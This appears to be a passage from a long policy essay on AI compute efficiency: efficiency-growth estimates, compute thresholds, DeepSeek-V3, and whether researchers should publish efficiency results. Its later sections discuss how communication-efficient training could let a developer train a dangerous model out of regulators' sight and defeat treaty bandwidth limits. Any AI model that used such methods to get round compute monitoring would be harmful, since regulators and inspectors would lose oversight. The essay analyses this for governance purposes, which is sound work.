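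The lowest of the common estimates, about a threefold gain per year, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected results from language models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a formula that uses a model's size, training data and date to predict how well it guesses text. The compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months. The paper covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it leaves out gains from reinforcement learning.

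Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at 6 by another route. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute F as

capability = k log F + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods. To find k, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which includes models of several sizes built with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Using only one generation of Llama at a time gives anything from 4 to 20, and with statistical error the range is 1 to 50.

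The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). "Catch-up" progress is how quickly later developers can match an existing model with less compute. For each of several levels on an index of test scores, the analysis fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median of the resulting rates is 16× a year, and an average weighted by the analyst's trust in each level is about 60×. As a check, the analysis compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The second, released seven and a half months after the first, did better with about a tenth of the training compute. It also generated far more text to reach its answers, so some of the computation had moved from training to inference.

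| Fall in compute per year | Source | What it measures | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | Leading models, without distilled ones | 1.3 years |
| 16× | MIRI, median | Catching up, distilled models included | 0.8 years |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, distilled models included | 0.6 years |

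Critics of the 60× figure objected that a few inefficient models produce it. If one company reaches a new capability level with mediocre methods and an enormous amount of compute, the next company to reach it will seem to have made a breakthrough. Something like this happened when Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched xAI's Grok 3 about a week later with far less estimated compute, although algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. The analyst reran the figures without the two models critics had named, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. The weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, so those two models don't explain the result. The broader concern that inefficient models can distort the figure remains, because the rates for single levels range from 2× to about 30,000× a year. MIRI's overall estimate for the following year is more cautious, at 20× with an 80% interval from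 2× to 200×.

The 60× rate is also hard to believe over longer periods. After two years at that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP would take 2.8 × 10²¹, less than a twentieth of what the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the EU's example used. The median of 16× seems a better guide to how fast others can follow the leaders when they are free to learn from the leaders' models. For a developer without access to a good teacher model, a rate closer to 6× is more appropriate. As Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, some methods help large runs much more than small ones, so neither figure is safe to apply at every scale.

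Epoch AI doubts that lowering the threshold on a schedule would be enough. A schedule could account for better algorithms, but distillation and reinforcement learning have also changed how much ability a FLOP provides, and nobody understands well how the different kinds of training combine. The joint article still describes thresholds as useful for choosing which models to examine, since a developer knows its compute budget before training and an auditor can check it afterwards. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper, likewise recommends them only for this purpose.

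### The training compute of Claude

Until recently, defenders of fixed thresholds could reasonably reply that leading developers were increasing their training compute fast enough to keep their models above any fixed line, whatever happened among models trained with less compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. On that forecast, regulators would have too many models to deal with.

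Figures from Anthropic make the reply less convincing. Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. He added that outsiders had typically overestimated the compute, and credited algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from the same post, in which three successive Claude models had almost the same pre-training results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability after further training.

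A threshold of 10²⁶, which California's law uses to define a frontier model, therefore missed most of the year's models from one of the leading developers. One model above it is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under the law. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies only to frontier models, so it doesn't cover a model below the threshold, however capable that model is. The EU's lower threshold probably still covers many of the same models, though Kaplan gave no figures for individual ones.

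The figures also matter for proposed international agreements. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed to one, Plan A, under which developers would share their algorithmic advances openly. The rationale was that inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. If a frontier model takes less compute than the planners assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner, and sharing algorithms openly speeds this up further.

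Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that Kaplan's statement covers "most" models, and that the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If the most dangerous abilities first appear in the largest models, a verification scheme has more time. Nesov guessed that a Fable-class model needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that the newest methods reduce this by about a factor of three, so copying it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

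### The access effect and the performance effect

So far, efficiency has looked like a gift to whoever is behind. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that it helps the leaders as well. Their model has two effects:

- The **access effect**: a given level of performance takes less and less investment, so more actors can reach it.
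- The **performance effect**: a given investment buys more and more performance, so every actor, including the largest, gets further.

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, their summary of the paper, Heim and Pilz illustrate the access effect with image recognition. Training a program to classify a standard set of pictures with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper chips and better algorithms both contributed to the drop.

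Suppose that a large company can use 10²⁶ FLOP and a small one 10²⁴, and that some dangerous ability requires 10²⁶ with today's methods. The large company can reach it now, and the small one can reach it once methods are 100 times as efficient. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, that takes ln 100 / ln g years, or 2.6 years at 6× and 1.7 years at 16×. By then, the large company can do what would take 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods and may have found a more dangerous ability, so it stays ahead even though the first ability has spread.

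Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time between the leader's discovery and its spread. Governments can use this time to prepare if the leader warns them, and the leader can use its stronger model to build defences, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Heim and Pilz expect this approach to work less well in biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence. They add that some dangerous tools, such as specialised biological models, may never need much compute, and in those cases the leader would have no particular advantage in finding the danger first.

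The model makes two strong assumptions. The first is that every actor's investment stays constant, but leaders have increased theirs faster than others, which widens their lead. The second is that everyone gets each improvement at the same time, which is roughly what happens when researchers publish. If a company keeps an improvement to itself, it gets the performance effect and nobody else gets the access effect. Other forces help those behind. A leader may release its parameters, or a task may reach a point where more performance is of no use.

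How much the access effect matters depends on who else has chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably use under half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest belongs to companies with no interest in building frontier models, but there is plenty of hardware that could run a published improvement.

### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, together with the parameters and a detailed technical report. The model is a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a small part of the network, here 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters. Only those count in the formula for training compute. With 14.8 trillion tokens of training data,

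C = 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or about a third of the EU threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released five months earlier, had used about 11 times as much, and DeepSeek's report has V3 ahead of it on most tests. Some of that difference reflects Meta's choice of a conventional design, in which every parameter works on every token, and not five months of progress.

DeepSeek's report on V3 puts the cost of training at $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the purchase of the cluster, whose 2,048 chips alone would have cost about $60 million at roughly $30,000 each. V3 also learned some of its reasoning by distillation from another DeepSeek model, R1, and the 5,000 chip-hours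 that the report lists for the last stage of training probably don't include the computing used to make R1.

The $5.6 million is therefore far less than DeepSeek spent developing V3. It is a better estimate of what a competent follower would pay for computing to repeat the run, since the follower can read which designs worked and skip the experiments that failed. Publication increased this access effect.

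The performance effect was visible too. By the time V3 caught up with the seven-month-old GPT-4o, OpenAI had already released o1. American companies could also read DeepSeek's report and apply its methods on many more chips. But the critical period was short. DeepSeek released R1, its answer to o1, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI showed the first version of o1.

DeepSeek's V3 is weaker evidence against export controls than many people took it to be. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first US rules and could sell it in China until the US tightened them in October 2023. Much of the engineering in V3's technical report deals with those slow links. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.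 Efficiency work let DeepSeek get more out of the chips it had, but it could have used the same methods to go further with more chips.

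## How much difference does publishing one result make?

DeepSeek's report on V3 spared other developers many failed experiments, but few publications describe a whole frontier model. A typical efficiency paper adds one improvement to the hundreds that appear every year, and someone else might have published the same one a few months later. A paper's counterfactual impact is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it.

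### A rough calculation

The difference depends on how large the efficiency gain is, how soon others would publish the same result, how many developers already know it, and how many of the rest can use it.

Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability falls g-fold a year, and that a new method cuts it by a further factor m. The method is then worth

Δ = 365 × ln m / ln g

days of ordinary progress. With a gain of 1.2× and a background rate of 6× a year, that is 365 × 0.182 / 1.792, or about 37 days. A developer who adopts the method reaches each new ability 37 days sooner. If the background rate is 3×, the figure is 61 days, and if it is 16×, 24 days.

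The head start lasts only until somebody else publishes the method, say in six months. A developer that would otherwise have reached some dangerous ability in month four gets there 37 days early, but one that would have reached it in year three gets there no sooner, because it would have had the method by then anyway. If the original date is equally likely to fall at any time in the next five years, the chance that it falls within those six months is 10%.

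Suppose also that half of the relevant developers already use something equivalent, and that half of the others lack the staff or hardware to adopt the method. The expected effect, averaged over all of them, is

37 days × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.9 days

Most of these inputs are guesses, so the result of "less than a day" is not very reliable. The calculation is more useful for showing which guesses matter.

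| Case | Head start | Chance that it matters in time | Share who lack it and can use it | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× gain, others publish in six months | 37 days | 10% | 25% | 0.9 days |
| 1.2× gain, nobody else publishes for five years | 37 days | 100% | 25% | 9 days |
| 3× gain, others publish in six months | 224 days | 10% | 25% | 6 days |
| New route worth 10×, others publish in three years | 469 days | 60% | 50% | 141 days |

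The last case is about 150 times as large as the first. It could describe a developer with chips at twenty sites whose links are too slow for joint training. If a new method lets the developer pool the chips, a single run gets ten times as much useful compute as one site could supply, even with half of the chips' work wasted. The effect of such a method also can't be measured only in days. If governments are negotiating a treaty that relies on limited bandwidth between sites, it matters a great deal whether they learn of the method before or after they sign.

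Averages can also understate the effect. If the danger comes from whichever developer gets there first, only one of the developers likely to be first needs to lack the method and be able to use it. The last two factors then drop out, and the effect in the first case rises from 0.9 days to 3.7. The calculation also ignores any further results that other researchers build on the published one.

### Do other people find the same things?

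The six-month wait was an assumption, and the history of science gives it mixed support. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, took such "multiples" as a sign that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists and enough people are working on the problem. Two years earlier, he had made the stronger claim that all discoveries are in principle multiples, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts. One of the examples is close to the case of a researcher who withholds work, since the physicist Henry Cavendish left many results unpublished and others later rediscovered them.

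But Merton also wrote that with fewer people working on a problem, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable", a condition that people who cite multiples often leave out. A list of successes doesn't show how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many researchers it takes to make a discovery likely within a given time.

Studies of independent discovery suggest that, for most results, no one else is about to make the same discovery. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% had already been beaten to publication on their current project, which implies a chance of about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, where a central databank records finished work before publication, more than one team was working on 2.9% of the proteins. If a result has a 2.5% chance of being rediscovered each year, the median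 wait is 27 years.

Important results attract more competitors. The most popular group of proteins in the same databank had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. For obviously important ideas, Clancy tries a rate of 10% a year, which gives a median wait of six and a half years. A median of six months would require a rate of 75%.

Parts of efficiency research are probably crowded. Every large developer wants faster attention kernels and cheaper training, has people working on them, and can measure success in dollars. Other parts are more like the ideas Clancy considers most fragile, whose importance is clear only in retrospect. Few groups worked on training over slow network links in 2023, so a longer wait for another group to find the same result seems more plausible there.

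A recent case from theoretical computer science shows how soon a second group can reach the same result. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the worst-case time needed to find out whether a logical formula can be true grows exponentially with the number of variables (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which presents a refutation by an internal Claude model, appeared the next day. Anthropic dates its core algorithm to 16 October, so its model did not need OpenAI's paper. Neither company was directly seeking a faster product. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is no better than trying every possibility on any input that fits in a computer.

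If OpenAI had kept its proof secret, the world would probably have had Anthropic's within days or weeks. But this case may not be typical, because the problem was famous and had been open for about 25 years, and two companies with similar models had reason to try it at the same time. People also notice such coincidences, while nobody keeps a list of the results that only one laboratory found.

### Does AI-assisted research shorten the wait?

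The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access to their models. For 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a METR team studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

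The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4× when the data include other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on Anthropic's released models alone, one could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from a single jump.

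Overall progress also depends on compute, so efficiency gains must have sped up by more than overall progress has. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that they are two to three times faster. At 2.5 times the old rate, a 1.2× gain equals 15 days of progress instead of 37. If other leading companies have similar help from AI, they might also rediscover the gain in two or three months instead of six.

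That applies to companies with the strongest models, and they may not publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks its competitors don't yet know all of it. Public discoveries don't match METR's estimate. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from August, found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities but no dramatic one in the discovery of optimisations, and added that companies may well be making discoveries they don't disclose.

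For a developer who relies on published work, the wait ends when somebody publishes or leaks the method, however many companies have privately found it. AI-assisted research could therefore make a paper nearly worthless to the leaders, who would soon have had the method anyway, and leave its value to everyone else much as it was. A safety-minded researcher who worries mainly about the access effect should take little comfort from how fast the leading laboratories rediscover things. (Followers can use AI for research too, but with weaker models than the leaders have in-house.)

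### Who could find it, and who could use it?

How many others could make the same discovery depends partly on how much hardware it takes. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, used the original papers to estimate how much compute went into the experiments behind 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or to a machine with eight H100s. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100.

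A quarter of the innovations used a negligible number of FLOP, because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and nobody had to train a model to check the result. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Testing ZeRO, which divides a model's memory needs among many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Hundreds of university groups and small companies could have done the half of this research that needed the least compute. A researcher who withholds such a result is relying on none of them having the same idea. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which have enough chips for the experiments. But among innovations that used more than a negligible amount of compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year, and on current trends the median innovation in 2028 will need the equivalent of about 1,000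 H100s.

These figures probably understate the resources needed for discovery. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work showing that the methods were reliable in large models. The figures also omit innovations that companies kept secret, and Barnett left distributed training to future research.

The cost of testing at scale matters because some methods prove useful only at scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known improvements from small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most of the improvements were worth less than 1.5× individually. Together they gave 7.9×, while multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7×, so the combined gain was about a third smaller than expected on a logarithmic scale.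 The same reduction would shorten the 37 days in the worked example to about 25.

The largest gains grew with compute. Replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer increased efficiency about 8× at the poorer of two performance levels and 29× at the better one. Extrapolated to the compute of a notable model in 2023, the gain was 352×. On a logarithmic scale, that gain and a correction to the balance between model size and training data together accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, so this is a long extrapolation, and a small error in the fitted trend would change the multiples a lot.

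If they are right, the same paper can help different readers by very different amounts. Davidson gives a hypothetical method that provides a 1.1× gain in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and a 4× gain in one of 10²⁵. At a background rate of 6× a year, those gains equal 19 days of progress for the small developer and 282 for the large one. Publishing a scale-dependent method therefore contributes less to proliferation than its headline figure suggests, and more to the progress of the leading companies.

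A method is also harder to rediscover if its gains appear only at large scale. A small group may come across it, see a gain of 10% or none at all, and drop it. Only a developer with a lot of compute can find out that it works, and a paper that reports the large-scale test gives that knowledge to everyone. In such cases the evidence can be harder for others to produce than the idea. Many groups could have run the first DiLoCo experiments, but far fewer could have carried out Google's later run across four regions.

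### The dispute over silence

Safety researchers have debated this on internet forums, where one post asked people to stop publishing ideas, insights and research about AI altogether. It argued that safety is a race, and that many more people are trying to build powerful AI than to make it safe. Since both groups read the same papers, it argued, almost anything useful helps the wrong side more. The post rejected the excuse that a single contribution is small, because the total danger is the sum of many small contributions. It also rejected the excuse that an idea is "already out there", because a known idea can still gain attention.

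A second paper on a known method may still do harm by drawing attention to the method. Merton observed that scientists often overlook a published discovery until someone makes it again, and that repeated discoveries are more likely to be noticed and used.

Critics replied that a safety researcher's speculations are unlikely to speed anyone up, because researchers already have plenty of ideas, ignore most papers, and struggle to know which ideas work. This is a good defence of publishing conceptual work, but not of publishing efficiency work, which usually comes with a measured gain as evidence that it works. One critic of the post made this exception and advised anyone with a tested trick for using chips better to reconsider publishing it.

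Another reply compared the number of researchers working on safety and on capabilities. Suppose ten people work on capabilities for every one who works on safety, and all are equally good. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, progress there would speed up by less than 10%. If they all stopped publishing instead, and this slowed safety research by half, their silence would slow safety far more than capabilities, because they are too few to have much effect on capabilities.

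The conclusion depends on averages that may not hold in a small field. If 20 people in the world can make training over slow links work, and five of them withhold their results because they worry about the consequences, the field loses a quarter of the effort. The conclusion also assumes that safety research would slow by half, but that assumption is about people who stop sharing safety results. A researcher who withholds a training method can still publish everything else. Defenders of the original post added that safety work has sometimes helped capabilities out of proportion to the number of people involved. Their example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped turn text predictors into popular products, though others dispute how much difference the safety researchers made.

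The post was weakest where it dismissed the size of an effect. If only the direction counts, a paper that advances a dangerous ability by an hour must go unpublished, even if it greatly helps the people who monitor AI systems. But the post is right that small contributions add up, since ten gains of 1.2× multiply to about a sixfold improvement.

### "Someone else will publish it"

Ten research groups could together make a year's progress even though each group's result made almost no difference by itself. The same can be true of a single result. If three groups have the same method and all intend to publish it, each group's decision makes almost no difference because the others would publish anyway, yet the method becomes public only because of these three groups.

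The wait for rediscovery depends on how many other groups would publish, so it grows as more of them hold back. Suppose that ten other groups are equally likely to find a method and publish it, and that the median wait is six months. If five of them would stay silent, the median wait rises to a year. If nine would, it rises to five years. One group's restraint achieves little where most others would publish, because the least cautious group sets the date (the unilateralist's curse), but restraint shared by most of the field can achieve a lot. "Someone else will publish it" is therefore a reasonable claim about a crowded field of companies with no interest in holding back, but a poor one about a small field where most of the experts share the same worry and each is waiting for another to hold back first.

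A researcher can also roughly check this claim by asking which groups are working on the problem, whether they have the hardware, and whether they usually publish. If a competitor will publish within six months, withholding the result does little harm either. The public gets the method half a year later, and the researcher can then build on it openly, having lost mainly the credit for being first.

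## What does the principle of differential technology development imply?

Differential technology development is the principle of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so it concerns the order in which the two arrive more than the overall pace of research. Keeping a training method secret for six months therefore achieves little unless somebody uses the time, for example to finish a way to detect the training runs that the method makes possible.

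### The principle

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper about threats to humanity's survival. Bostrom doubted that a ban could stop a technology with large commercial potential, at least one that needs no rare materials or large factories, but people can still influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He recommended "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous.

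The benefit can be put as a length of time. If a dangerous technology becomes available at time R and the protection against it at time P, the world is unprotected for

U = max(0, P − R)

Suppose inspectors will be able to verify distributed training in four years, and somebody else will rediscover and publish a new training method in three years if its inventor withholds it. Publishing now would make the method public four years before inspectors are ready. Withholding it would cut that gap to one year, and extra funding that brought verification forward by a year would then close it. But if work on verification takes four years and starts only once the method is public, the gap is four years whenever publication happens.

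*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea for governments, research funders and companies. Its model is climate policy, where low-emission technologies reduce the harm from fossil fuels. The paper distinguishes four classes of technology. Most of the standard examples below come from a book chapter, also called *Differential Technology Development*, by Sandberg, one of the paper's co-authors. The last column applies the classes to efficiency work.

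| Class | Definition | Standard example | Possible efficiency result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Does harm or could cause a catastrophe | A long-lived toxin | A method that makes scattered chips useful for one large training run |
| Safety | Modifies a risky technology to make it less harmful | Carbon capture at a coal plant | Compression that lets a company add a checking model to its service |
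| Defensive | Reduces the risk without modifying the risky technology | Encryption that quantum computers can't break | Cheaper inference for finding flaws in one's own software |
| Substitute | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Solar power | A small distilled model that does a narrow job in place of a large general one |

One result can fall into all four classes. Quantisation to 4 bits lets a company afford a checking model, a software firm search more of its own code, and a clinic use a small model for transcription. It also lets anyone run a capable open model on unregistered hardware. The rounding procedure is the same in each case, so the class depends on who uses it and for what. Sandberg concedes that the principle works less well for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are mixed and hard to predict.

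Communication-efficient training fits the scheme awkwardly for another reason. Sandberg counts tools for monitoring compliance, such as trustworthy verification methods, as safety technologies. A limit on the bandwidth between groups of chips would also be a safety technology in this sense. A better distributed optimiser (the part of a training program that adjusts the model's parameters) may do harm mainly by making that limit ineffective, even if the models it trains are slightly worse than conventionally trained ones.

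### The argument for withholding

Applied to a single efficiency result, the principle suggests this argument:

1. A governance lever reduces the risk from advanced AI.
2. The result weakens that lever.
3. Publishing the result brings no protection of comparable value.
4. Therefore the researcher should withhold the result, or delay it until a protection is ready.

People disagree about whether the means of governing AI reduce risk. Even those who think they do can reject either of the other premises, or accept all three and still doubt that withholding efficiency work would help.

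### Does the result weaken the lever?

Efficiency work can weaken one means of governing AI without affecting another. A faster attention kernel, for example, weakens export controls but not compute thresholds. Knowing that a result improves efficiency is therefore not enough to conclude that it weakens governance. The researcher also has to identify which means of governance it weakens and how.

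People are often bad at predicting such effects. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military value, and military censors let him publish it openly. American engineers translated it and used it in designing the stealth bomber. Sandberg tells this story as a warning, but thinks prediction is easier when the risk follows from a technology's defining feature, when progress is incremental, or when the technology spreads slowly enough for people to observe the effects.

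Communication-efficient training is easy to judge by its defining feature, because its purpose is to reduce the communication on which a bandwidth limit depends. A new way of choosing training data is harder to judge, because it may help small developers more than large ones or the reverse, and its effect on a threshold depends on how regulators respond.

Sandberg's survey of past bans also helps explain why efficiency matters. Bans tended to work when the technology needed large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people wanted it, or when a single body could decide and enforce. They tended to fail when the incentives to develop the technology were strong and it was "lightweight", meaning that people could develop it cheaply in places that are hard to monitor. The incentives to train frontier models have always been strong, but training them has also required visible infrastructure.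 Each efficiency gain makes a given model a little more lightweight, and so closer to the technologies that Bostrom thought nobody could reliably ban.

### Does a comparable protection follow?

People who favour publishing usually point to three protections: more safety research, cheaper monitoring of models, and earlier warning for regulators.

Cheap training and inference let people outside the large companies study safety. Bostrom considers a similar claim in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), and gives two reasons why outsiders' work might favour safety, even though they can also work on making systems more effective. First, developers can more easily deceive themselves about a system's safety than about its abilities, because tests of ability give clearer feedback, so outside criticism is more valuable for safety. Second, outsiders have less to gain from a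 company's success, so they may spend more of their effort on the public good.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, respond to the related argument that researchers must advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems. They argue that researchers can already work on many neglected safety problems. For the rest, they say, safety researchers can wait for others to improve the models, since capabilities research is not neglected.

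That reply works well against building a stronger model for the sake of safety research, but less well against efficiency work, which can give more people access to an existing model. A university with 16 H100s can run eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. Compressing the model to 4 bits lets the university run 16 copies and do about twice as many experiments. Much safety research examines finished models in this way, but far fewer safety researchers train large models from scratch across distant sites. Compression therefore helps safety research much more than a communication-efficient optimiser does.

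Cheaper inference also makes it more affordable to have a second model, a safety classifier, check every output for dangerous content. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that designers will include more safety features if these cost less. How much a given efficiency gain helps depends on what it makes cheaper. Suppose that a model with 70 billion parameters writes 1,000 tokens and a classifier with 8 billion parameters reads them once. At about 2 operations per parameter per token, the compute is:

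- writing: 2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 1,000 = 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP
- checking: 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 1,000 = 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP

The classifier check adds about 11% to the cost of inference, and it would still add about 11% if a new method made all inference three times cheaper. A company with a fixed safety budget could then check three times as much text, but it would be at the same relative cost disadvantage to a rival that checks nothing. Only a method that helps the classifier more than the main model, such as distilling the classifier into a smaller one, reduces that disadvantage. If the classifier alone became three times cheaper, the check would add about 4%. A general saving also benefits people who run downloaded models with no classifier.

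Publication can also warn regulators of what is possible. Something like this has already happened. A Google paper prompted Jack Clark to draw attention to the policy problem, and the American rule on remote access to chips now covers linked data centres. But Bostrom points out that society can prepare if developers are open about their systems' capabilities and their plans, even if they keep the technical details private. A regulator needs to know that somebody has trained a model with 12 billion parameters over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, but does not need the code.

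Announcing that a method works without publishing it also has problems. Outsiders can't easily check the claim, and a well-staffed competitor may learn all it needs from the fact that the method works. In one simple model that Bostrom cites, more openness about capabilities makes the race between developers worse even when it reveals nothing about how to build the systems. Warnings also become less valuable with repetition. The first paper on training over slow links gave governments new information, but a tenth paper that makes the method 20% better mostly helps people who want to use it.

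### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) provides a more systematic comparison. OpenAI had delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse. Both OpenAI and its critics borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers normally publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maker time to fix them. The paper examines whether those arguments apply to AI.

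The framework has two main factors on the attackers' side. The first is counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. The second is their capacity to absorb and apply the knowledge, which depends on whether they read such research, how much they need besides the paper, and how easily they can turn defensive knowledge to offensive use.

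The same two factors apply to defenders, who may already know of the danger or be unable to use the information. Whether publication leads to a defence also depends on how many more people will look for one, whether an effective one exists, and how difficult or costly it is to spread.

Shevlane and Dafoe limit the framework to deliberate misuse. They leave out the wider effects of proliferation, such as military instability, and all benefits unrelated to security. Applying the framework to an optimiser therefore extends it beyond its intended scope. In the table, the attacker is a developer that would use the method to train a dangerous model out of regulators' sight, and the defenders are regulators, treaty inspectors and cloud companies.

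| Factor | Software vulnerability | Communication-efficient optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because flaws are easier to find than scientific discoveries | The best-staffed probably would, others much later |
| Can attackers apply it? | Easily, once somebody has written the attack program | Only with good engineers and many chips |
| Do defenders need the publication? | Yes, if the maker doesn't know of the flaw | Yes for the first warning, much less for later refinements |
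| Who will work on a defence? | The maker's own engineers | A small number of verification researchers |
| Does an effective defence exist? | Usually a patch that removes the flaw | Only partial ones, such as tracking chips |
| How hard is it to spread? | An automatic update may be enough | It may take new rules, a revised treaty or new hardware |

The optimiser is harder for attackers to use than a software flaw, which counts in favour of publishing, but almost every consideration about defence counts against it. Programmers can often patch a flaw within weeks, after which the published attack no longer works on updated machines. The optimiser has no similar fix, because no update can make distributed training need as much bandwidth as it did before.

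Shevlane and Dafoe take a closer parallel from locksmithing. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, and these systems were in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Regulators who had built a treaty around bandwidth limits would face a similar problem if published research made those limits ineffective.

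Regulators could lower the limit, but they would have little room to block training without also blocking services that run models for users. Suppose a group of chips serves 1,000 users at once, sending each of them 50 tokens a second at about 4 bytes per token. It needs an outgoing link of 1.6 Mbit/s. In the earlier example of a model with 10 billion parameters, data parallelism needed 16 Gbit/s on average, 10,000 times as much, so a regulator could easily choose a limit that allowed the service and blocked the training. The version of DiLoCo that used the least bandwidth in that example needed 8 Mbit/s, only five times as much as the service.

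Publication makes the most difference to actors in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. For a communication-efficient optimiser, these might be companies with competent engineers and several medium-sized data centres. Google doesn't need the paper, and a hobbyist with one graphics card can't do much with it. Releasing code extends the zone to less skilled groups.

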